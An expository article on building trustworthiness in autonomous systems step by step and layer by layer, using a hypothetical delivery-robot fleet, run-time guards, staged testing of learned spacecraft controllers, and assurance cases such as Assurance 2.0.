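# Trustworthiness in autonomous systems: combining assurance, transparency and human accountability in steps and layers

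## What trustworthiness means and why it is built in steps and layers

An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi, a Mars rover or a software agent that edits code, is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Its trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify relying on it for a stated task under stated conditions. Nobody can establish those properties all at once for a complex system, so engineers and regulators divide the system, and the organisation around it, into layers that different people can check. They also give the system more freedom in steps, as evidence about its behaviour builds up.

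Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, distinguishes autonomy from ordinary automation by the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. People want autonomous systems for this ability, but it also makes confidence in them hard to establish, because testers cannot test situations that nobody has thought of.

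A hypothetical company runs twenty delivery robots on a fenced business campus. The knee-high robots travel at walking pace and carry parcels and lunches between buildings. Everyone who works on the campus has had a short briefing about them, and one supervisor monitors the fleet and can stop any robot remotely. In their first year, the robots cover 50,000 kilometres and injure nobody. The company now wants to send them onto the pavements of the surrounding city, where they will meet kerbs, dogs, toddlers and people who have never heard of the company, and the city has to decide whether to allow it.

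### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. Either can change without the other changing. A campus employee who walks in front of the robots without looking trusts them, whether or not they would stop for her.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) plots how ready a technology is and how far people trust it on separate axes. High trust in an unready system is overconfidence and leads people to use it where it is unsuited, while low trust in a ready system leaves a good tool unused. People tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust at its first error. A pilot in one study the paper cites thought a single mistake would probably make pilots switch a system off. Very busy operators, however, often rely on automation they do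 not trust at all. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system is.

Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to engineering. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from a US defence research institute, uses the episode to show that different audiences need different arguments. The passenger list may have reassured travellers, but it was irrelevant to a regulator. Tate also objects to the phrase "building in trust" because trust, unlike durability, depends on what particular people come to know and feel about a machine, which no design choice can settle in advance.

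Tate defines a system as trustworthy if, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and if the people it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly. The third condition is easy to overlook. Tate cites computer aids for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but raised costs in clinical practice without improving detection. A car that requires sudden, decisive action from a bored driver fails the same condition, however well it drives the rest of the time. By this definition, trustworthiness has to be assessed for the machine and its users together.

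### Which qualities count

People agree less on the particular qualities that make a system trustworthy than on the general idea. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) collected the qualities named in over 60 papers and standards, grouped words of similar meaning, and sorted them into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, "regulatability" (how easily outsiders can verify and understand the system) and ethics. The categories run roughly from what an engineer can measure to what people have to judge. They are useful but slightly untidy. Safety has no category of its own, and the definition of security includes accountability as well as reliability, which already has its own category.

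The lists that went into the review differ more than the total suggests. The Trustworthy Software Foundation names five facets: safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security. Thiebes and colleagues name five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, preserving human decision-making, being just and being easy to understand. Only safety and avoiding harm are similar.

In a later review of 128 works, *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) also found no unified view. The lists they found, in a study led from Karlsruhe, ranged from five to forty or more qualities. The two reviews even summarise S. K. Devitt's work differently. Chance and colleagues report its two pillars as reliability and accuracy, while Máté and colleagues report them as competency and ethical integrity.

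Máté and colleagues trace the disagreement to four sources:

- Authors mean different things by "autonomous system". Máté and colleagues count a rule-based autopilot with no AI in it; Dstl's definition of autonomy requires AI.
- They worry about different features of autonomy, such as opacity in one paper and behaviour that changes with learning in another.
- They write for different parties. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor and no leaked pictures of the living room, while a certification agency wants documents on electrical safety that the owner will never think about.
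- They work in fields where failure costs very different amounts.

Máté and colleagues propose a small core that each application can add to. The core has two pillars: ability, meaning that the system dependably does what its makers intend, and assessability, meaning that the people concerned can evaluate whether it does. Privacy and fairness are outside the core because they determine what the makers ought to intend, so individual applications add them as requirements. Máté and colleagues call their mapping of the literature onto the pillars interpretive, and nobody has yet tested the model on a system where much is at stake. The model also places accountability under assessability, treating it as a matter of tracing an event to a person. Tracing is necessary, but it does not by itself make anyone compensate a person who is injured.

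The qualities that make a system trustworthy can conflict, whichever list is used. Chance and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a crowded market square. If safety were all that mattered, the car should never move, because a stationary car harms nobody, but then it would be useless. A human driver edges forward and the crowd parts. How assertively to drive depends on the place and on local manners, which is one reason to define trustworthiness for a stated task and conditions rather than as a single score for the machine.

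### Assurance, transparency, oversight and accountability

Four further terms describe what people do about trustworthiness. It helps to attach each to the question it answers.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a claim about a system. Engineers set it out in an assurance case, a written argument that links a top claim to evidence through smaller claims. When the top claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. Assurance does not guarantee that the claim is true. Dstl advises assessors to try to make the system misbehave, and adds that those who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

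A system is transparent if the people who need to know can find out what it does, why, and where it fails. The information has to reach each of them in a form they can use. For example, an investigator wants a time-stamped record, while a pedestrian wants to know within about a second whether the robot has noticed her.

Human oversight is a person's ability to monitor a system and to stop, correct or override it in time. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to answer for what the system does and to bear the consequences.

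Each of these can work while the others fail. Suppose the delivery company has excellent evidence that its robots are safe, but one of them knocks over a visitor. The company blames the software supplier, the supplier blames an out-of-date map, and the supervisor was looking at another robot. This is a responsibility gap, where harm has happened and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Dstl notes that responsibility is easier to trace when an operator deliberately uses a machine to do harm than when a system under the operator's supervision does harm without being instructed to.

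Suppose the contract makes the supervisor answerable for everything the fleet does, but her screen shows only positions and battery levels. She cannot see that a robot has mistaken a crouching child for a bollard, so making her responsible gives the family someone to blame but does not protect the child. A full view of the robot's perception would help, but it is of little use if the stop command arrives three seconds late. Even if she could stop the robot instantly, assurance would still be needed to establish whether it was sensible to start it that morning.

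### Levels of autonomy

Several industries use numbered levels to describe how much a system does for itself. The best-known scale is for cars. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sets out its levels, usually called the SAE levels after the engineering association that publishes them.

| Level | Name | Who does the driving while the feature is on |
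|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person, with sustained help with either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The person, who must watch the road while the feature handles both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, in limited conditions; a person must be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, in limited conditions, including reaching a safe state if something fails |
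| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, without those limits |

A level of driving automation describes how a feature divides the work of driving between the driver and the system. It applies only while that feature is on, so the same car can move between levels during a trip. The level also reflects the roles the designers intended, regardless of what people do. Under the ISO/SAE definitions, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running is still the driver.

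Operating domain and scope both get confused with level. The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which a system has approval. In ISO/SAE's examples, a Level 3 feature drives in heavy traffic on motorways with controlled access, and a Level 4 feature drives within a marked-off city centre. Scope is the range and sophistication of what the system can do. A robot vacuum cleaner needs almost no human help, but its scope is tiny. Chance and colleagues observe that it can manage with three actions (stop, rotate and drive) on a flat floor.

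So a higher level does not mean a better system, and "more autonomy" is often a poor description of what a company is asking for. The delivery robots already drive themselves, and their level would stay the same on the city's pavements. Their scope would grow a little because they would have to cross roads, and their operating domain would grow enormously.

### The trust gap

A city council may want to see how a company's robots behave on pavements before it allows them there, but the company cannot show this until the council allows it. Engineers call this problem the trust gap. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basic barrier to putting AI in control of spacecraft, because a lack of testing keeps a system from being trusted, which in turn keeps it from being tested.

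The gap is widest in space. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) points out that the stakes are very high and there are few chances to demonstrate anything in orbit. Engineers also cannot go to Mars to repair a rover. Ground tests are of limited help because no laboratory reproduces radiation, gravity and dust together. Dstl's guide describes two errors: adopting a system while it is still unsafe, and waiting so long for certainty that people lose years of benefit.

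How much confidence people need in a system depends on how much is at risk, so trust does not have to be all or nothing. Dstl ties this to exposure: thousands of passenger aircraft flying for decades call for a great deal of assurance, while a handful of machines running briefly may call for much less. Allowing three robots on two quiet streets for a month requires less assurance than allowing two hundred across the city, and the month yields evidence that could not be gathered on a campus.

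NASA got past the gap in this way with AEGIS, software that picks out rocks for a Mars rover to examine. Hobbs and colleagues recount in their 2022 paper that the rover team first let AEGIS plan more and more of an observation without carrying it out, and only then let it act. They loaded it onto the rover Opportunity in December 2009, almost six years after landing, when the main mission was complete and the team could accept a risk. It went into routine use on the rover Curiosity in 2016, and the later rover Perseverance had it from the start of its main mission. The example is encouraging, but when AEGIS chooses badly, scientists only lose an observation. The delivery company has no pavement where mistakes would do so little harm.

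### Steps and layers

Building trustworthiness incrementally means widening a system's use as the evidence grows. In a staged release, a company starts with limited use and extends it gradually. A gate between stages is a decision point where somebody must produce specified evidence before the system gets more freedom. Tate observes that each of these decisions implies its own assurance case that the system is ready for the next step, and that letting a machine onto a test range requires different evidence from certifying it for use.

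Building trustworthiness in layers means making and checking claims at each layer, from the controller that turns the wheels up to the regulator. For the delivery robots, the claims might be as follows. The wheel controller keeps the speed below six kilometres an hour. A run-time guard, a simple and separately checked component that overrides the main controller near a safety limit, cuts the motors if anything comes within half a metre. The route planner keeps the robot on permitted paths. The supervisor can see trouble and stop a robot before it hurts someone. The company maintains the fleet and compensates anyone it injures. The city checks what the company tells it and can withdraw permission.

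A technician can test the lower claims on a bench in an afternoon, but testing the upper ones requires watching people at work, reading contracts and, in the city's case, having the legal power to act.

Each step places much greater demands on some layers than on others. Beyond the fence, the wheel controller does nearly the same job as before, so most of what the company learned about it over 50,000 kilometres still applies. But the route planner now has to deal with roadworks and market stalls, and the supervisor gets more alarms, some of them unfamiliar. The company faces claims from people who never agreed to share a path with its machines, and the city has to supervise an activity that used to be private. The campus record is good evidence for one part of the new case and almost none for another, and a council that hears only "50,000 kilometres without an injury" cannot tell which part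 the record supports.

The layers also affect one another. Tate argues that safety, security, reliability and usefulness are so entangled in a self-driving car that separate teams of specialists can no longer deal with them one by one, as they could for a toaster. Breaking a large claim into smaller ones is also harder than for traditional machines because, as Dstl notes, the top-level requirements tend to be vague. The city may want a robot to behave considerately on a crowded pavement, which is harder to break down into things a technician can test than a requirement to stop within half a metre.

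## Dividing a system into layers that can be checked

Engineers have to check a requirement to stop within half a metre differently from a requirement to behave considerately. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) sorts an autonomous system's decisions into three layers so that engineers can apply suitable methods to each.

The reactions layer is feedback control, such as the continual small corrections an autopilot makes to hold a heading. The rules layer contains explicit requirements for behaviour in normal situations, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer covers situations where no rule fits, or where the system ought to break one. Fisher and colleagues compare this layer to airmanship, the judgement people expect of a good pilot.

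In a delivery robot, the reactions layer keeps the speed steady and steers around a bin, while the rules layer keeps the robot on permitted pavements and makes it wait at a red light. If roadworks close the pavement and the only way past is ten metres of road that the robot is not normally allowed to use, the principles layer decides whether to use the road, wait or turn back.

Fisher and colleagues separate high-level decisions (the rules and principles layers) from low-level control, partly because a regulator sometimes needs to know why a system did something. A car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit or because speeding looks like the only way to avoid a crash, and its speed alone doesn't show which. If programmers write the high-level decisions in terms of explicit beliefs and goals, an inspector can tell the two cases apart. The three layers need not be three separate programs,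 but an inspector has to be able to find the decisions to examine them, which is hard when one neural network turns camera images directly into steering. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, say that no rigorous validation techniques exist for such designs and recommend combining learned parts with conventional ones.

### What engineers can verify at each layer

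Fisher and colleagues review the main ways of checking software. Four of them matter most here:

- **Testing and simulation** run the system, or a model of it, through chosen situations. They can reveal a fault but cannot show that none remain, because testers only ever try a sample.
- **Model checking** uses a program to explore every state that a model of the system can reach. It either confirms that no state breaks the requirement or produces a step-by-step path to one that does. The result is only as good as the model, and large systems have too many states to explore.
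- **Theorem proving** has a specialist construct a mathematical proof that the system meets its requirement, and a trusted program checks each step. It can handle very large systems, but it takes great skill, and a failed proof does not come with an example of what goes wrong.
- **Run-time verification** compares the system with a formal requirement while the system is working. It is no use for events that must never happen even once, since detecting a collision does not undo it.

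At the reactions layer, engineers rely on simulation, testing and proofs that a control loop will settle instead of swinging ever more widely. Model checking is less suitable because speed and position vary continuously, so engineers have to drastically simplify how they model the motion or add heavy numerical methods. The delivery company could prove that its wheel controller keeps the speed at or below six kilometres an hour with a given motor on a given slope, but the proof would not show whether the real motor, tyres and pavement behave as the equations assume.

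Model checking works better at the rules layer, where the choices are distinct, such as stop or go and left or right. Engineers have used it on air traffic control systems and communication protocols, and one team checked the decision-making program of an uncrewed aircraft against part of the rules of the air. A model checker could confirm that the delivery robot never starts to cross when it has classified the light as red. But the proof would still hold if the camera misread a red light and the robot crossed.

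The rules are another weak point, because they were written for people and leave out what people take for granted. A human pilot would notice a missing wing, so no rule requires pilots to keep checking that both wings are there. Software will check only if somebody thinks to specify it. A system can also satisfy a rule in a useless way. Fisher and colleagues point out that an automated air traffic controller could prevent every collision by grounding every aircraft, so the regulator also has to specify how much traffic the system must handle. They judged in 2020 that the available tools could not turn whole written standards into formal requirements.

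Much less can be checked at the principles layer. Researchers have model-checked small programs that rank bad outcomes and choose the least bad. For example, a failing drone should cross a forbidden boundary over empty land if the alternative is crashing into a town. Model checking can confirm that the program follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is right or that the drone will recognise the emergency. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer. They also mention an aircraft whose engine exploded, setting off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely, and software that replaced the pilot would have to do the same.

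Designers can reduce their reliance on this layer by limiting the operating domain. Fisher and colleagues report that driverless underground trains in Nuremberg had run for over a decade without an accident, on tracks where obstacles are rare. Trams meet pedestrians, animals and fallen trees. The delivery company is moving its robots from conditions like the underground's to conditions like the tram's. It could tell them to stop and call the supervisor whenever no rule covers a situation, but a person would then have to make the judgement.

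### From human intent to motors

Control engineers usually divide a system by what each part passes to the next. In their 2026 spacecraft paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe a chain in which a mission planner turns a human operator's intent into tasks, and a task-execution layer turns each task into a request for a route. A path planner turns the route into waypoints, a trajectory planner turns the waypoints into desired positions or attitudes (the directions the craft points), and a low-level controller turns those into thrust or wheel speeds. Information also flows back up the chain, so the path planner can detect that the craft is late and the mission planner can alert the operator that a task has become impossible.

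The two schemes overlap only partly. Low-level control belongs to Fisher and colleagues' reactions layer, but rules can apply almost anywhere along the chain. For example, a ban on certain streets constrains the path planner, while a speed limit constrains the controller. The chain has no separate place for deciding to break a rule. On a spacecraft, the human operator at the top would traditionally decide that, which works if there is time to ask. But the chain does show where one team's work meets another's, which matters for checking because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, different companies may build different layers.

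The delivery robot company can use the chain to identify which commands and signals to test, and the three-layer framework to identify which kinds of decision those tests have to cover. Testing the path planner only on open pavements would check a real component but leave the roadworks problem untested.

### How a run-time guard works

Engineers cannot yet prove much about a large learned controller, so they often put a run-time guard between it and the motors. The same arrangement can protect a machine from a human controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

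A guard that switches between two controllers goes through the following cycle many times a second:

1. The main controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as continuing at the present speed.
2. The guard uses a model of the machine's motion to predict the state that the command would lead to.
3. The guard checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
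4. If it could, the guard passes the command on unchanged. If not, the backup controller takes over and, for example, brakes.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states the same rule mathematically. The system uses the proposed command if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and the backup command otherwise.

A state belongs to the safe set only if the backup controller can keep the machine out of trouble from then on. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In the 2021 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

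Consider a delivery robot somewhat faster than those on the campus. It travels at 2 metres per second (m/s), its brakes start to act half a second after the command, and they then slow it by 1 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.5 + 4 ÷ 2 = 3 metres.

Suppose the robot is 3.1 metres from a person standing still, and the guard checks every tenth of a second. The main controller is set to continue. If it did, the robot would be 2.9 metres away at the next check, too close to stop in time, so the guard brakes now and the robot stops ten centimetres from the person. A rule that cut the motors at half a metre, like the one on the campus robots, would act too late at this speed, because the robot travels a metre before the brakes act.

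Now suppose it rains, and on the wet surface braking slows the robot by only 0.5 m/s every second, half the dry rate. The robot still covers 1 metre during the delay but then needs 4 metres to brake, so it stops in 5 metres. A guard designed for a stopping distance of 3 metres still brakes at that distance, and the robot hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. The program contains no mistake, and a proof of its correctness would still be valid for a dry pavement. Hobbs and colleagues warn in the tutorial that a guarantee based on a model no longer holds once the real machine differs significantly from the model.

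The company could design the guard for the worst surface it expects. The robot would then brake for anyone within 5 metres even on a dry day, and would hardly move on a crowded pavement. Alternatively, the company could slow the robot in the rain. At 1.5 m/s the robot needs exactly 3 metres to stop on the wet surface, so the original distance is enough, provided the robot receives a signal that the pavement is wet.

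Few machines have a safe set that can be written as one line of arithmetic. For the others, the guard can simulate the backup manoeuvre and check that it ends in a state engineers already know to be safe. That state could be a standstill for a wheeled robot, a circle in clear air for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Longer simulations are less accurate, and a guard that checks only sampled moments may miss a violation between them.

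Some guards adjust the proposed command as little as possible instead of switching to a backup. On a busy pavement, such a guard might slow the robot slightly where a switching guard would stop it completely. How much a guard can do also depends on its position in the control chain. Hobbs and colleagues explain in the spacecraft paper that a guard with access only to waypoints cannot directly enforce limits on speed or torque, and tends to intervene unnecessarily. If the delivery company buys a sealed drive unit, it may be unable to install the guard it prefers.

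A guard works the same way whatever is inside the main controller, so engineers can verify this small, simple component thoroughly without repeating the work each time the learned controller changes. However, the 2021 tutorial presents guards as an addition that doesn't replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### Testing a learned controller from simulation to orbit

Hobbs and colleagues followed one learned controller through several test stages into orbit. The controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards for good results. It had to point a small satellite's sensor in a commanded direction while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The network chose only attitude waypoints, and the satellite's attitude control subsystem carried them out.

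The team tested in closed loop at every stage, so each command changed the simulated or real satellite and the network had to respond to the result. Traditional spacecraft testing often feeds software recorded data. This can show whether the software runs, but the recorded readings don't change in response to its commands, so a controller that would slowly turn the satellite the wrong way can still pass.

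| Stage | Real parts in the loop | What Hobbs and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with textbook equations, thousands of runs | None | The team trained and stress-tested the network here; no specific fault |
| More detailed simulation of the satellite | None | Added confidence in performance; no specific fault |
| Processor in the loop, ten runs | The spacecraft's processor | Commands came too often for the satellite to settle between them, and the waypoint calculation contained an error |
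| Hardware in the loop, eight runs | The processor and a twin of the satellite's attitude control board | Close agreement with the flight; no specific fault |
| Orbit | The whole satellite | The network kept the sensor clear of the Sun and gave up accurate pointing to do so |

The team skipped the stage of its framework in which robotic arms or low-friction platforms imitate a satellite's motion, mainly because this controller did no visual sensing.

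In orbit, the Sun gradually moved towards the sensor's target direction. The network turned the sensor away and kept the 45-degree margin from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, this took the sensor more than 30 degrees off target, which broke the pointing requirement. Turning away was the right choice because the Sun margin was the safety limit, while pointing off target loses some observing time.

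The study also tested a watchdog, a statistical model that uses a network's internal activity to estimate how well the network is about to perform. Unlike a guard, it only gives a warning. On the flight data, its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the pointing requirement was no longer met. The watchdog also scored how unfamiliar the situation was, and this score stayed low because the flight resembled the simulations used to build the model. The result is therefore good evidence that the watchdog can warn early in familiar conditions, but it does not show how well the watchdog would work in unfamiliar ones, where operators would need it most.

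Flight and ground results agreed closely, with attitude usually differing by less than 5 degrees. The largest gaps appeared while the satellite settled after a big turn. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. However, they made the comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand. They acknowledge this and say that tests before a flight are mainly useful for showing trends and expected limits. The comparison shows that the simulators reproduced the satellite's motion well once they had the right starting conditions.

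The two faults at the processor stage are the best evidence for testing in steps, because the team could correct them on the ground, where it was easy to try again. Hobbs and colleagues do not explain why the error in the waypoint calculation went unnoticed in thousands of earlier runs, so it is unclear whether finding it required a real processor or just another check. They name no fault that was found only at the hardware stage. Nobody deliberately broke a sensor or actuator at that stage either, which would have been a harder test.

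One successful flight cannot show how often this method would let a dangerous controller through. Measuring that would require tracking many controllers, including bad ones. The study also leaves evaluating the guard's performance to later work. Its results support the modest claim that careful ground testing can prepare a narrow learned controller for a task where mistakes are manageable.

### When layers that pass their tests fail together

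Suppose the delivery robot's path planner misses one obstacle in a thousand, and so does its guard. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle about once in a million. But suppose they share a camera, and nearly all the misses happen when low sun blinds it. Then both miss about one obstacle in a thousand, and the guard catches almost nothing that the planner misses. Testing the planner and the guard separately would give the same figures in both cases.

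The parts of an autonomous system normally share information so that they stay consistent. In the design that Sifakis and Harel propose, perception feeds a single model of the surroundings, which the system uses to choose its goals and plan how to reach them. If a parked pushchair is missing from the model, every later decision can be wrong even if it follows reasonably from the model.

A German satellite shows how much can depend on one instrument. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes a neural network that turned the small satellite InnoCube by commanding its reaction wheels, which spin one way to turn the craft the other. During the experiments, the satellite calculated its relative attitude from its gyroscope alone. After launch, the team estimated that the raw readings were off by about 0.76 degrees per second around one axis. Without a correction, the calculated attitude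 would drift by roughly 46 degrees in a minute, and the controller would point the satellite in the wrong direction. The team corrected the readings, but it also used the gyroscope to measure pointing accuracy. The reported errors of less than one degree therefore show how closely the controller followed the gyroscope, not where the satellite actually pointed. The team chose this deliberately, to judge the controller separately from the sensors.

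The usual remedy is a second sensor of a different kind. The delivery company could give the guard its own ultrasonic sensor, which low sun does not affect. That would not help with the wet pavement if the planner and the guard both rely on the same braking figure, which can happen even when two teams write the programs separately, if both take the figure from the same data sheet.

The backup action also rests on assumptions. Stopping was nearly always safe on the campus, but a robot that stops for a blowing plastic bag halfway across a city street may be in the path of a bus. The guard would have done what its designers intended, and the route planner would have been right to use the crossing. The fault lies in the definition of safety, which held on the fenced campus but which nobody revised when the operating domain changed.

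Layers can also interfere with each other even when each works as intended. The controller for InnoCube learned in simulation with no limit on how fast the satellite could rotate. After deploying the controller but before first testing it in orbit, the team tightened its safety limits so that the guard would shut the controller down as soon as rotation exceeded 20 degrees per second on any axis. A large turn could therefore trigger the guard and end the manoeuvre. Djebko and colleagues tried the original controller anyway on 30 October 2025, and it brought the satellite within one degree of its target in 114 seconds. They then trained it further with the new limits in place. The overly frequent commands in the American study were a similar problem, because the waypoints and the satellite's response caused trouble only in combination.

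*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) reports another unexpected problem with InnoCube in orbit. The wheels sometimes took up to about 20 seconds to start after a command, although the controller issued a new command every second. The controller coped, and the guard never had to intervene in the reported experiments. This is a good result for the controller, but it doesn't show that the guard would have worked in orbit. The F-16 rescue is better evidence for guards in general, although it involved a different machine with a human pilot.

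A software update can improve a robot's learned controller and still make the robot more dangerous. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that the success of a safety subsystem depends on the kinds of demands that the learned controller makes on it. Suppose an old controller makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes in a million kilometres and the safety subsystem catches 990 of them, leaving 10. A new version makes only 100 over the same distance, but half are of a kind that the subsystem cannot detect, which leaves 50, five times as many as before.

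Engineers need not verify a guard again after an update if a proof covers every possible command and the proof's assumptions still hold. They do need to verify it again if they are relying on a success rate measured with the old controller. On a city pavement, the company will probably have both kinds of evidence.

Designers have several partial defences against these failures. They can calculate with a range of braking strengths instead of a single figure, train the controller with the guard's limits in place, and retest the whole system in closed loop after changing any layer. They can also monitor assumptions while the robot is running. If the robot takes longer to slow down than its model predicts, it can treat the surface as slippery and reduce speed before it meets anyone. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar approach for detecting when a verified model no longer matches the environment,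 but its developers had tried it only on an example simpler than any real autonomous system.

None of these defences helps much against a combination that nobody has imagined. Sifakis and Harel argue that traditional risk analysis relies on designers listing every cause of danger in advance, which is unrealistic in a setting as varied as a city. They see simulation and testing as the only feasible way to check a whole autonomous system, although existing testing theory needs much more development for this. The delivery company should therefore choose tests that stress several layers at once, such as a wet crossing in low sun with a bus approaching. It also needs to record assumptions, such as the dry-pavement braking figure, where the people responsible for every layer will see them, such as in an assurance case.

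## Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Besides recording assumptions, an assurance case lets outsiders check the whole argument for relying on a system. The method comes from older industries. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the UK offshore industry adopted safety cases as a result of the public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop some of the most advanced AI models, now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024, the same paper notes.

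An assurance case begins with a top claim, such as "these robots are safe enough to use on these streets". The context specifies which robots, which streets and what counts as safe enough. A strategy explains how the writers divide the top claim into subclaims. They keep dividing until evidence, such as a test report or a proof, directly supports each of the lowest subclaims. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, for example that the tests used an old version of the software.

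Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the 1990s, has goals, strategies and solutions. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has much the same parts, called claims, arguments and evidence. A reader can follow a branch down and notice when a claim has no evidence beneath it, though the diagram itself adds no evidence.

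### A small case for the delivery robots

The delivery company asks the city to allow three robots on two quiet streets for a month. The top claim in its assurance case is that the robots are acceptably safe on those streets during the trial. The context limits the trial to daylight and six kilometres an hour, with one supervisor watching all three robots. The context must also define "acceptably safe", perhaps as no more likely to injure a pedestrian, per kilometre, than a mobility scooter. The strategy is to go through the layers one at a time.

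| Layer | Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel controller | The robot never exceeds six kilometres an hour | A proof for the control loop and bench tests of the motors | The proof assumes a gentler slope than the one on the second street |
| Run-time guard | The guard stops the robot before it hits anyone in its path | A proof for the guard's program and braking tests | The company did all the braking tests on dry ground |
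| Route planner | The robot stays on permitted pavement and crosses only when the way is clear | Simulated journeys and 200 staged runs past roadworks and market stalls | Low sun makes the camera misread a red light |
| Supervisor | She notices a robot in trouble and stops it in time | Timed drills with realistic alarms | The drills lasted twenty minutes and her shift lasts eight hours |
| Company | It keeps the brakes, maps and software in the condition that the tests assumed | Maintenance records and a named engineer who approves every update | Someone sends out an urgent update without retesting |
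| City | It hears of every incident and can halt the trial the same day | A reporting agreement and a power to suspend the permit | The company decides what counts as an incident |

The table makes it easy to question each layer, but it doesn't cover the interactions between layers. A robot that stops in front of a bus because of a plastic bag can satisfy the first three subclaims and still cause a crash. To support the top claim, the company also needs to show that the layers don't interact dangerously. It could add a branch on interactions, or organise the case around hazards, such as "a robot stops in the road", and follow each hazard through every layer.

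### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter way of writing these arguments. In current practice, subclaims often make the claim above them likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. This usually requires an extra statement, which they call a side claim. For the delivery robots, the side claim would be that the subclaims cover every way the robots could injure someone, and it would need its own evidence, such as a hazard analysis. Early in a project, when nobody can support the side claim yet, the writers can mark the gap with a placeholder, which stays in the diagram until somebody resolves it.

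They treat evidence just as strictly. It has to be more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false, because otherwise it cannot help anyone decide between the two. One measure that they discuss, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the two likelihoods:

(P(evidence if the claim is true) − P(evidence if it is false)) ÷ (the sum of the same two probabilities)

The measure is positive for useful evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence that counts against the claim. For the claim that the route planner can cope with roadworks, a planner that can cope might have a 90% chance of passing all the staged runs, and one that can't might have a 30% chance. The measure for passing them all is then (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. If the campus had no roadworks, the measure for its record of 50,000 kilometres without an injury is zero, because a planner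 that couldn't handle roadworks would have been just as likely to produce that record as one that could. Driving another 50,000 kilometres on the campus would not change this.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers into the formula. They think that asking the question informally, with answers such as low, medium and high, gives most of the benefit. Asking it also improves the wording of claims. In one of their examples, an analyst reports that a system "passed N tests". Someone points out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the analyst changes the claim to N successes in a row and no other failures.

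They distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, for example if the company did all its braking tests on dry ground. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log entry showing that a robot took 3.6 metres to stop on a wet morning when the guard allowed for 2.5. The company can answer the first by testing in the rain, but for the second it has to change either the robot or the claim.

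People who write a case want it to succeed, so they may not look very hard for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. The second team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

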